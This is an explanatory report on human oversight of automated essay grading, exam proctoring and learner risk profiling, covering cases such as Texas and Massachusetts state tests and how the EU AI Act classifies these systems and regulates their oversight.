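# Human oversight of automated grading, learner profiling and exam proctoring

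## What do these systems do, and where does a person come in?

Schools, universities and exam boards use artificial intelligence (AI) to mark written work, monitor exams for signs of cheating, and predict how learners will do. Each of these uses can lead to a decision that matters a good deal to one person, such as a grade, a misconduct hearing or a place in a lower maths group. "Human oversight" means the arrangements that let people understand, question, override and stop an AI system while it is in use. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires it for much of this software, and some testing authorities elsewhere have written versions of it into their own procedures. However, a person can be involved at some point in the process without making any difference to the result.

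### An essay grader

Texas publishes an unusually full account of how its essay grader works. Pupils there sit the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which include short written answers and longer essays. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how an automated engine gives every English-language answer its first score. The engine takes the text of the answer and scores it on the same rubric that human scorers use. An essay can receive up to three points for developing and organising ideas and up to two for language. The engine also produces a confidence value, which estimates how likely it is that a human would have given the same score.

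At least a quarter of the answers then go to human scorers. The agency sends them answers with low confidence values, which often sit on the border between two scores, and unusual ones, such as those with very few words or text mostly copied from the reading passage. If a person scores an answer, that score is final; otherwise the engine's score counts. School districts receive the results, and a low score can lead a pupil to retake the test. Most pupils who take the December test are retaking it for that reason, according to The Texas Tribune (2024).

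University tools usually stop one step earlier, with a draft. *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026) describes lecturers who paste essays into an AI tool or click a button in their existing course software. The lecturer gets back a draft mark or comments, then decides whether to release, change or discard them.

The purpose of a mark matters a great deal. Summative assessment counts towards a grade, a qualification or a decision about whether a student moves on. Formative assessment is meant to help the learner improve and doesn't affect the final grade. The same software can do both, for example by commenting on a draft and later marking the finished essay. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that EU law relies on this distinction when it classifies educational AI systems by risk.

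### A proctoring tool

Proctoring is the American word for invigilation. In *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education*, a set of slides from the European Commission's AI Office, Limante gives the example of a system that a school or university runs during in-person exams. It recognises movements and objects to detect unauthorised materials or devices. For exams at home, systems typically use webcam images, sound from the room and a record of the screen.

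Proctoring software flags exam sittings for human attention, often marking the moment in the recording that triggered the flag. The flag may go to an invigilator during the exam or to a misconduct officer some days later. The consequences for the student range from none to a withheld result, a hearing and a lost qualification. A flag does not establish cheating, because a student who looks away from the screen may be reading notes or thinking.

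### A model of the learner

A college might want to know in week six which first-year students are likely to fail. A model can compare each student's attendance, earlier grades, late submissions and log-ins to the course website with the records of past students, and give each student a risk score. A tutor then gets a list with the highest scores at the top. A student near the top might get a phone call and extra teaching, or advice to switch to an easier course. A similar model recommends a course level directly. Both are forms of profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate, analyse or predict aspects of a person.

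Some systems send recommendations directly to students, without a tutor in between. OECD's *Teaching for today's world* describes one example, the Adaptive Learning System in Singapore's national learning platform. It uses machine learning to analyse students' answers, infer which concepts they have mastered, and recommend what they should study next.

A prediction is harder to check than a mark. A teacher who doubts an essay's mark can reread the essay, but a risk score predicts a failure that has not happened yet. If the college steps in, it may never find out whether the student would have failed.

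### Who builds the system and who uses it

EU law splits responsibility between two parties, the provider and the deployer. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority, usually a school, university or exam board in this case. If a university buys a proctoring tool, the company that sells it is the provider and the university is the deployer. A university that builds its own risk model and runs it under its own name is both.

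Oversight depends on both the provider and the deployer. The provider decides what the reviewer's screen shows, including whether it gives a reason for the score and a button to reject it. The deployer decides who reviews the cases, what training they get and how many cases they must review in the time available. Even a well-designed screen is of little use if the deployer leaves reviewers no time to look at it.

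### How widely teachers and exam authorities use them

Education Week (2026) put the share of US teachers who use AI tools at 34% in December 2023 and 61% in July 2025. Estimates of the share who use them for grading are lower and much less certain.

About one in three lower secondary teachers across OECD countries had used AI in their work in 2024. The OECD found that 26% of those teachers used it to assess or grade students and 25% used it to review data on participation or performance, so about one in twelve of all teachers used it for each purpose. The OECD has since said that teachers' use of AI has probably grown.

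Estimates of how many US teachers use AI for grading differ widely. Ipsos polled 545 schoolteachers in April and May 2026 for its *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026). About 62% had used AI to help with their work, and 15% of that group, or about 9% of all teachers, had used it for grading or written feedback. But *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, found that 45% of teachers used AI grading tools in the 2024–25 school year, and that between 30% and 40% used AI for remote proctoring.

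A fivefold gap is too large for chance, and growth in use can't explain it because the later figure is the lower one. The wording of the questions is a likelier explanation. Ipsos put its grading question only to teachers who had already said that they used AI to help them. Laird and colleagues asked about a list of uses, and 24% of their teachers reported that AI had appeared in a tool they already had. A teacher whose quiz software scores short answers could easily say yes to one survey and no to the other, so it would be unwise to quote either number alone.

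Surveys of teachers also miss the systems that teachers do not choose. In Texas, the engine scores pupils' essays regardless of what their teachers think of AI. Government Technology reported that New Jersey's new state tests also use AI scoring, with people reviewing answers flagged as "unusual" or "borderline". None of these figures covers universities.

Guidance for teachers has not kept up with the use of these systems. Education Week reported that 82% of the 2,069 US teachers in a Gallup and Walton Family Foundation survey had received no formal guidance on applying AI to their work. Nearly 60% had no guidance of any kind on using it to grade or give feedback, according to K-12 Dive. Many of the teachers who are supposed to check these systems are therefore deciding for themselves how to do it.

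### False alarms and missed cases

Suppose that 1,000 students sit an exam and ten of them cheat. A proctoring tool flags nine of the ten cheaters and 5% of the honest students. In this invented example, the tool flags about 59 students, about 50 of whom are honest.

An honest student who is flagged is a false positive, and the one cheat who is not flagged is a false negative. The base rate is how common cheating is in the whole group, here ten in a thousand, and it largely determines what share of the flags are correct in this example. If 200 of the 1,000 had cheated, the same tool would have produced 180 correct flags and only 40 false ones. A reviewer who knows how accurate the tool is, but not how common cheating is, cannot tell how likely a flag is to be correct.

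A false positive from a risk model is a learner who would have passed anyway, and a false negative is one who fails without being offered help. The harm from a false positive depends on how the college responds. An unnecessary phone call does very little harm, but an unnecessary move to an easier course may close off subjects the student wanted to take later. Grading errors vary in size, and a mark that is two points out may do no harm in the middle of the range but a great deal at the pass mark.

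### The points at which a person can act

People can act before the system has scored anyone. In Texas, committees of educators review the questions, and educators then meet to choose sample answers that illustrate each score. The agency trains both the human scorers and the engine on answers it has approved, and it requires the engine to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with each other. People also decide which behaviour triggers a flag in a proctoring tool, which data go into a risk model, and how high a risk score must be before anyone acts. These decisions affect every student, though the people who make them may never see an individual case.

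After students submit their work, a person can mark it without seeing the machine's score and then compare the two. This takes as long as ordinary marking. It is quicker to review each output, with the proposed mark or flag on the screen, and accept or change it. The reviewer can use information the system lacks. Victor Lee, a Stanford education researcher, says AI has no contextual information about the students it assesses (Peetz Stephens, 2026, *How AI Could Help or Hurt Student Testing*). But the reviewer sees the machine's answer before forming their own, which makes automation bias more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

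Reviewing only a sample takes even less staff time. Massachusetts has people rescore 10% of the essays in its state tests after AI has scored them. In 2025 a technical fault still gave about 1,400 of some 750,000 essays the wrong score (Boston.com, *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025). A teacher in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit the essays. When a district administrator reread three of them, one went from zero to six out of seven. If the 10% was a random sample, it should have included about 140 of the wrongly scored essays, but among 75,000 rescored essays these could easily be mistaken for ordinary disagreement between markers. Sampling is good at detecting faults that affect all essays, but a pupil whose essay is outside the sample gets no human check.

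Deciding a case is a separate job from reviewing the system's output. A misconduct panel can agree that the camera picked up a phone and still accept that the phone was off and in a bag. An adviser can agree that a student's attendance is poor and know that the student has been in hospital. An appeal can follow the decision. In Texas, a parent or the district can ask for a human to rescore an answer, for a fee that the state waives if the score changes. Appeals reach only the students whose families or teachers notice a problem, and those who notice one may not be able to tell what caused it. The superintendent in Lewisville, Texas, told The Texas Tribune that her district had seen a "drastic increase" in zeroes in December 2023 but could not tell whether the question or the new scoring was to blame. The state agency pointed to other factors.

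With a "human in the loop", a person acts on every case before the result takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and intervenes when something looks wrong. Texas uses both. A person settles the score for the answers that go to human scorers, and staff monitor the daily results for the rest. Whether this split is sensible depends on whether people receive the answers that most need a human scorer, and there is some evidence that they do. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the state's own study, found that the engine performs poorly on exactly the low-confidence answers that it passes to people.

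### Two hundred marks in an hour

A lecturer might have 200 essays of 1,500 words each to mark. An AI tool has proposed a mark for each one. The university's software will not release a mark until she clicks "approve", and she approves all 200 in an hour.

That is 18 seconds an essay. At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, she would need six minutes to read each one and twenty hours to read them all. It is easy to see why she wanted the tool. Copeland calculates that a lecturer who reads 50 such essays once and writes 200 words of feedback on each is reading and writing 85,000 words in total, nearly the length of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

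In 18 seconds she can spot a blank page with a mark of 70, or a zero beside the name of her best student, but she cannot tell whether an essay deserves 58 or 66, because she has not read it. Formally, a person is in the loop for every case, which is not true in Texas. The university can truthfully report that a member of staff approved each mark, and the log will have 200 approvals under her name whether the tool was right every time or wrong on thirty essays. This is nominal sign-off, a human approval step that exists on paper but has little or no effect on outcomes.

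This can happen even if she isn't lazy. Her department may have cut the hours it allows for marking because the tool was supposed to save them, leaving her with full authority to change any mark but no time to find out which ones need changing. But if she had marked all 200 essays herself the week before, 18 seconds would be enough for a real check of her mark against the machine's. The question is whether her involvement would have led to a wrong mark being corrected.

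## Which education systems count as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act classifies software by its purpose, so the lecturer who approved 200 marks in an hour was using a high-risk system, and would have been even if she had read every essay. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers and deployers must meet certain duties, including human oversight under Article 14. For education, those duties start on 2 December 2027.

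Article 6 of the Act sets out two routes by which an AI system can count as high-risk. The first covers AI in regulated products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which are grouped into eight areas, including education and vocational training (point 3). The list is exhaustive, so a use it omits is not high-risk under this route, even if it matters a great deal to the student.

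The most detailed guide to point 3 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But the Commission wrote them partly for the national authorities that supervise providers, so a provider that ignores them takes a risk.

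### The four uses in point 3

- Point 3(a) covers systems that determine access or admission to an institution or programme, or assign people to one. Software that assesses university applications falls here, as do municipal systems that allocate school places. The Commission adds tools that decide who is eligible for a scholarship, since money can determine who gets to study.
- Point 3(b) covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, meaning what a learner knows or can do when measured against a standard. Essay graders belong here.
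- Point 3(c) covers systems that assess the level of education a person will receive or be able to access. A placement test is the obvious case. A system that recommends whether a student should move up to a harder course also counts.
- Point 3(d) covers systems that monitor and detect prohibited behaviour during tests, which is what proctoring software does. The exam can be online or in person, and the system can work live or from a recording.

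The European Commission reads "educational and vocational training institutions" to include public and private bodies, from nurseries to adult education. Point 3 applies to systems for use "in the context of" such institutions as well as within them, so it seems to cover systems used by an exam board that marks a school's papers. Tools mainly for training teachers fall outside point 3, though the employment rules may cover them.

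### Who classifies the system

The provider decides whether an AI system is high-risk before putting it on the market. It must base this decision on the system's "intended purpose", which includes the uses described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A grading tool is therefore high-risk if its provider markets it for grading, even if no school has bought it yet.

General-purpose chatbots, which some of Copeland's lecturers were pasting essays into, are harder to classify. If the provider presents a chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the chatbot's purpose. Forbidding grading in the terms of service is not enough to exclude it if the advertising shows teachers marking essays with the chatbot.

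If a university uses the chatbot for grading even though the provider has clearly and consistently excluded that use, the university has changed the intended purpose and can take on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights group, has asked the Commission to specify when deployers take on these duties, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*.

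A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding an "approve" button for a human reviewer. The European Commission reasons that human involvement does not change a system's purpose. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having that oversight cannot exempt a system from the category. However, the work people do may help the provider show that the system itself performs only a minor task, and the Act exempts some minor tasks.

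### Marks that count and marks that don't

The European Commission reads point 3(b) as covering only summative assessment. This includes final grades and any earlier grades that contribute to them, so software that marks a weekly quiz worth 5% of the course is high-risk. The Commission excludes formative software, such as tools that comment on drafts, adjust the difficulty of exercises or tutor students. Singapore's Adaptive Learning System would probably be excluded too if a European school used it only to choose practice questions.

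Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on how its output is used. One of the Commission's examples is a learning assistant that gives students feedback and produces a report with grades, strengths and weaknesses at the end of each unit. Its use is mostly formative, but the teacher also uses the reports when deciding end-of-term grades, so the Commission classifies it as high-risk.

Apps that students choose for themselves are not high-risk unless they lead to a credential that public authorities recognise. For example, a language app is not high-risk when a student chooses it to practise Spanish, but it may be if it awards a recognised certificate.

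CADE reports that CDT Europe wants formative assessment treated as high-risk too, because it can significantly influence how students do. This is more convincing for software that chooses a pupil's work than for software that comments on it. A pupil whose software gives her easy exercises all year may reach the final exam without having met the harder material, and no one will have made a decision she could contest. A tool that corrects her French accent doesn't seem to pose the same danger. A rule that separated these two kinds of software might work better than either position, though teachers would still disagree about some products.

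### The filter

A system can match one of the four uses and still escape the category. Article 6(3) of the Act, known as the filter, exempts a listed system if its task meets any one of these conditions:

- It is a narrow procedural task. Software can sort applications by the level of study that each applicant wants. If it scores or ranks them, or labels some documents "useful", it is making a value judgement and no longer qualifies.
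- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by checking a teacher's finished exam paper for ambiguous wording. The improvement must not change anyone's rights or their legal or economic position.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. A tool might notice that a teacher has begun to give low grades for work that used to earn high ones. It can lead to a changed grade only if a person properly reviews the case, including everything the first marker considered.
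- It prepares for an assessment without being part of it. Indexing and translating the documents in an application would qualify.

All four conditions for exemption rest on the idea that an exempt system does not materially influence the decision. The European Commission says that providers must read the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also assesses linked systems as a whole, so a provider can't break an essay grader into harmless-looking modules and exempt each one. *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers anticipate.

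The provider assesses whether its own system qualifies for the exemption, and no authority approves this in advance. The provider must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and then register the system, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The European Commission does not accept that a tool proposing draft marks meets the fourth condition. Providers of grading tools will probably find this condition the most tempting, since a draft mark looks like preparation for the real one. A system may count as preparatory if it gives the reviewer general information, such as the rules that apply to the case. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case does not qualify, because it plays a decisive role in the decision. A proposed mark of 58 for a student's essay is a specific evaluation, whatever the lecturer then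 does with it.

Systems within point 3 that profile people are always high-risk, so the filter cannot exempt them. The European Commission expects systems within point 3 to profile people often. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, and that definition covers only automated processing. Since an AI system's processing is always automated, the Commission says providers need to check only whether the system uses personal data and whether its purpose is to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. Sorting students by age is not necessarily profiling, because it involves no judgement or prediction about them.

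Profiling matters only if an education system already falls within one of the listed uses, in which case it removes the exemption. A tool that profiles students for any other use can therefore remain outside the high-risk category.

### How the draft classifies particular tools

The Commission illustrates each use with examples. The table gives a selection, including the most contentious ones.

| Tool | Classification in the draft | Reason |
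|---|---|---|
| Grading tool that proposes grades for tests, quizzes and exams | High-risk, 3(b) | The grades count towards a final evaluation |
| Learning assistant that reports on each unit | High-risk, 3(b) | The teacher uses its reports when deciding grades |
| Placement tool that recommends beginner, intermediate or advanced classes | High-risk, 3(c) | It assesses the right level for each student |
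| Proctoring system that uses facial recognition, keystroke analysis and screen monitoring | High-risk, 3(d) | It looks for prohibited behaviour during an exam |
| System that allocates school places | High-risk, 3(a) | It assigns pupils to schools, and profiling closes the filter |
| Pronunciation tutor | Outside 3(b) | Students use the feedback to improve, and teachers do not grade from it |
| Course recommender for students' own use | Outside 3(c) | The institution does not use it |
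| Plagiarism checker for homework | Outside 3(d) | Students do the work unsupervised, with no live monitoring |
| Grade calculator | Exempted by the filter | It averages existing grades, a narrow procedural task |
| Exam quality checker | Exempted by the filter | It improves a paper that the teacher has finished |
| Tool that finds anomalies in teachers' grading | Exempted by the filter | It detects patterns, and a person reviews what it finds |
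| Tool that writes questions for an educator's assessment of a student's readiness | Exempted by the filter | It prepares for the assessment |
| Tool that confirms or rejects a proctor's suspicion | Exempted by the filter | The Commission says it improves a completed human activity |

### Examples that are hard to reconcile

The last row describes an online test in which a proctor notices a student who keeps looking away from the screen. The proctor runs an AI tool that its developer trained on known cheating behaviours. The tool analyses the student's data and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating, citing unusual keystroke patterns or excessive mouse movements. The proctor reads the report and may open a formal investigation.

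The keystroke report looks like profiling, because the tool uses personal data to assess whether one person's behaviour resembles that of cheats. The European Commission applies the term even to software that allocates school places by home address, siblings and available capacity.

The example also fits badly with the condition the Commission uses to exempt it. A suspicion is the start of an assessment, so it is odd to describe it as a "previously completed human activity". An improvement is also not supposed to change the position of the person it affects, yet the report in the example can help to put a student in front of a misconduct panel.

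The exemption has some merit because the tool examines only students whom a person has already noticed, so it cannot produce fifty false alarms of its own, as the invented tool in the previous section did. But an honest student who looks away while thinking is the sort of person the proctor will notice, and a false match would then seem to confirm the suspicion. A provider would be unwise to rely on this example, since it comes from a non-binding draft and the Act itself says that systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

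According to the European Commission, learning analytics platforms that track students' engagement and progress and give teachers "insights" are not high-risk, because they generally do not make final decisions about a student's path. Yet the Commission classifies the learning assistant as high-risk because a teacher uses its reports when grading. It also says that evaluations under point 3(b) may serve to steer students automatically towards remedial modules or more advanced content, but exempts adaptive systems that adjust the difficulty of the material.

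These statements can just about be reconciled if a system's classification depends on whether its output feeds into a grade. But the provider has to classify its product before any teacher has used it, and teachers can use the same dashboard to plan next week's lesson or to decide a borderline mark. A provider that advertises only lesson planning may keep its product outside the high-risk category, though the Commission's rules on intended purpose should bring the product into it if the provider hints at grading.

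The college's week-six risk model falls into this gap. If a high score leads only to a phone call from a tutor, the model resembles the analytics platforms that the Commission leaves out. If the model instead uses the same calculation to recommend moving the student to an easier course, it falls under point 3(c), and the filter cannot exempt it because it profiles students.

A grade calculator that only takes a weighted average may not be an AI system, since the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs. If the calculator did something more complex, such as adjusting for a harsh marker, it would be making a judgement about the grades, and the exemption would be doubtful. The example seems useful mainly for reassuring people who use spreadsheets.

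The exclusion of plagiarism checkers is easier to justify from the text of the Act. Point 3(d) mentions "tests", and the Commission takes this to mean a controlled situation such as a written or oral exam. By the same reasoning, software that claims to detect AI-written coursework also seems to fall outside point 3(d). But the risk to the student is no smaller when she writes an essay at home, because the essay can be worth more than an exam and a plagiarism finding can end her degree.

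### What assessment bodies and rights groups said

The e-Assessment Association, whose members include awarding organisations and technology companies, thought the draft needed finer distinctions. In *Not all AI in assessment is high risk*, the association asked for more assessment examples, and for examples that distinguish between systems that determine learners' results, systems that make recommendations to people, and systems that support the process without evaluating anyone. It accepted that strong safeguards are essential where AI materially influences results, and pointed out that regulated exams already have examiner training, moderation, statistical monitoring and appeals.

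The request for more examples is reasonable because the existing ones need improvement. The argument based on existing controls is weaker, because moderation and appeals may make the oversight duty easier for an exam board to meet but do not change what a grading system does. Massachusetts already had people rescoring a sample of its essays, but a teacher noticed the wrong scores. A separate category for recommendations would also need care, because the lecturer with 200 proposed marks was formally receiving only recommendations.

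CADE reports that CDT Europe, by contrast, criticised several of the draft's examples for wrongly suggesting that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk category, and wanted more emphasis on automation bias. The draft's treatment of identity checks seems open to this criticism. The Commission exempts a system that uses facial recognition to check that the right person is taking an exam, partly because a human proctor decides whether the student may continue. Yet it also says that a provider cannot obtain an exemption merely by requiring human involvement.

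CDT Europe also opposed suggestions that systems based on linear or logistic regression should be outside Annex III. Both are simple statistical methods, and logistic regression is a standard way to estimate the chance of an event, such as a student failing. Excluding it could take some student risk models out of the Act, regardless of how a college used them.

Some of this confusion was foreseeable. The Commission held an earlier consultation in summer 2025, before it wrote the draft. In its response, *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025), the AI Accountability Lab concentrated on education and set out to identify undefined terms and contradictions in the Act's criteria.

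### Systems that infer students' emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Legal 500 notes, so schools cannot wait until December 2027 to comply. It covers both selling these systems for this purpose and using them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

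A proctoring tool that detects a phone on the desk is high-risk, but it is lawful if it meets the requirements. If the tool also reads the student's face and reports that she seems nervous, that feature is unlawful even if a careful person reviews every report. Detecting that she has looked away from the screen is a claim about her behaviour, but it would become a claim about her emotions if the provider turned it into an "anxiety score".

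Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation* reports that groups including Access Now and Amnesty International warn that companies will try to use the exception for medical and safety reasons to pass off emotion recognition as health and safety tools. A school that buys a "wellbeing monitor" should therefore ask what the product infers and why. A system that qualifies for the exception may still be high-risk under point 3 or under a separate entry in Annex III for emotion recognition.

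Liberties (2025), a civil society organisation, asked the Commission to confirm that high-risk status does not weaken the ban. The draft does this for education, since it considers high-risk status only for emotion systems outside the ban.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. One reason was the lack of technical standards, which give providers a recognised way to show compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update from October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The new date will not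 move automatically if the other standards are late.

The classification guidelines are late too. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and the consultation on the draft closed in July. Legal 500 reported that the Commission had still not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) shows that the AI Act guidelines the Commission did publish that month concern transparency, such as the labelling of deepfakes. The classifications in the table could therefore still change.

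According to Legal 500, a high-risk system that is on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. The draft guidelines still give the old cut-off of August 2026. A private college could therefore keep using an existing proctoring tool after 2027 without the high-risk duties, as long as the provider does not significantly redesign it. Software companies update their products often, so it could matter a good deal whether a new version of the underlying AI model counts as a significant change.

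Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. State schools and public universities presumably count as public authorities, although their legal status varies by country.

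## What does the AI Act require of human oversight?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, says that oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In education these are mostly risks to rights, such as access to education and freedom from discrimination. Providers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. A lecturer approving 200 draft marks in an hour is probably a foreseeable misuse.

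The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider builds some of them into the software and can leave others for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 doesn't fix how many outputs a person must check, and one person can review a mark or a cheating flag. Only remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, has a set number of reviewers: two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

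Article 14(4) lists five things that the people who oversee a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests measures for each in a non-binding guide. Its examples are an insulin pump and a system that grants aid to families, so schools will need to adapt the suggestions to their own systems.

### Understand the system's limits

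Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected results.

A marker therefore needs to know which kinds of answer the tool scores unreliably before she opens the first script. For example, the grading screen might show a warning that the tool's marks are unreliable for very short essays. She also needs to see the marks for the whole batch, because a sudden run of zeroes may be obvious there even if no single zero looks odd.

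A reviewer of proctoring flags needs to know which kinds of innocent behaviour the tool tends to flag. A tutor with a risk dashboard needs to know which past students' data the model was trained on and what information it lacks. If the college has changed how it records attendance since that data was collected, every score could be wrong, and the tutor couldn't tell from a single score.

### Stay alert to automation bias

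Overseers must be able "to remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output. This applies especially to systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision, as most systems in education do. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they know of no earlier EU law that names any.

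They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify. A grading screen would then show a warning that AI can make mistakes, which markers would soon stop reading. AESIA recommends a "forced error mode", which tests users' judgement and how much they trust the system. A grading tool could have a practice mode in which some proposed marks are deliberately wrong, and a proctoring tool could mix recordings of honest students into its training queue. A risk dashboard could prompt the tutor to enter her own view of a student before it shows the score.

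Laux and Ruschemeier note that warnings may also make people so wary that they discount correct outputs, which harms the deployer and the people whose cases are being decided. A lecturer might, for example, change sound marks to prove that she is paying attention.

### Interpret the output

Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available for this. AESIA recommends explanations that move from the general to the particular, in language that suits the reader. It also recommends counterfactuals, which state what would have to be different for the output to change.

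For a proposed mark of 58, the grading screen could show the score on each criterion and what would have moved the essay into the next band. Markers should treat a chatbot's reasons with care, because it can write a plausible justification that has little to do with how it arrived at the mark.

A proctoring score of 87 is easy to misread as an 87% chance that the student cheated, so the queue should show what the number measures. The dashboard should also show whether a risk score of 0.7 means that about seven in ten similar students failed, or only that this student ranks higher than one who scores 0.6.

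### Disregard or override it

Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse what it produces. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard, has a separate clause for each of the last three. In marking, disregarding the output might mean grading a script as if the tool had proposed nothing, overriding it might mean replacing its 58 with a 66, and reversing it might mean undoing a mark that students have already seen.

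An override must reverse everything the output has triggered. If a proctoring flag automatically withholds a result, dismissing the flag should release the result. If a high risk score has already enrolled a student in a remedial course, the tutor needs a way to withdraw her, because hiding the score would leave her enrolled.

The effort needed to change a mark also matters. If lecturers can approve a mark with one click but need a written justification and a second signature to change it, the software discourages them from using their legal power to disagree.

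### Stop it

The last clause concerns intervening in the system's operation or interrupting it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

The safe state differs by system. A grading system should hold all unreleased marks and pass the scripts to human markers. Live proctoring software should stop monitoring without ending the student's exam, which can continue with a human invigilator. A risk dashboard should stop showing scores and cancel any automatic messages to students. Somebody on duty needs to be able to halt the whole university's marking, including on the night before results come out, but not every lecturer needs that power.

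### What the provider owes

Human oversight is one of seven sets of requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and the other six largely determine whether it can work.

- Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks, reduces them and revisits them as evidence comes in.
- Article 10 covers data governance. An essay grader that learned mainly from native speakers' essays may treat other students unfairly, so the provider has to examine whether the data suit the learners.
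- Article 11 requires technical documentation. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it includes the expected overall accuracy, the accuracy for specific groups of people, and foreseeable unintended outcomes.
- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically.
- Article 13 requires instructions for use, which tell the deployer about the system's capabilities, its limits and the oversight measures it needs.
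- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the accuracy in the instructions.

An accuracy figure is of little use to a reviewer if it comes from tests on different students or a different exam. A university buying an essay grader should ask how the tool performed on essays like those its students write.

### What the deployer owes

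Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). A historian may be competent to check a history essay but not a chemistry paper. A teaching assistant lacks authority if they need the head of department's permission to change a mark.

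The Act sets no maximum caseload for reviewers. The strongest basis for a duty to give them enough time is the word "support" in Article 26, and 18 seconds an essay seems hard to defend as enough. However, the same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so a university could argue that staffing is its own decision.

According to a summary by VDE, a German engineering association, the deployer must also suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. A school, for example, shouldn't feed faint scans of handwriting into a system built for typed answers. The deployer also has to monitor the system and keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months. Exam appeals can take longer than that, so an exam board would be wise to keep the logs until the last appeal has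 closed.

The automation bias clause binds only the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of this bias, such as workload and the working environment. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also make reviewers aware of the bias as far as they control its causes. They call this reading plausible, and no court will have to rule on it before the duties start to apply in December 2027.

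Most breaches by either party can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the National Law Review. Each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined, so a state school may be less exposed to fines than the company that sold it the software.

### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

Article 4 of the Act concerns AI literacy, roughly the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. It also covers systems outside the high-risk category, so it applies even to a school whose teachers use AI only to plan lessons.

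The AI Act originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, requires them only to take measures that support the development of that literacy. The stated reasons for the change are that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

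A school that offers its teachers a decent course may now satisfy Article 4 even if some of them learn little from it. But the amendment doesn't change the separate duty in Article 26, which requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary training. An optional webinar on chatbots won't qualify a member of staff to review cheating flags. AESIA recommends that training for high-risk systems include an assessment of what people have learned.

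### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Under Article 27, bodies governed by public law and private organisations that provide public services must assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before first using it. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary for the education sector, says that educational institutions typically fall into these categories.

State schools and public universities should therefore expect to do one. A private school that provides publicly funded education, or an exam board that awards national qualifications, probably should too. The position of a commercial college that sells short courses is less clear, because it depends on whether its teaching counts as a public service.

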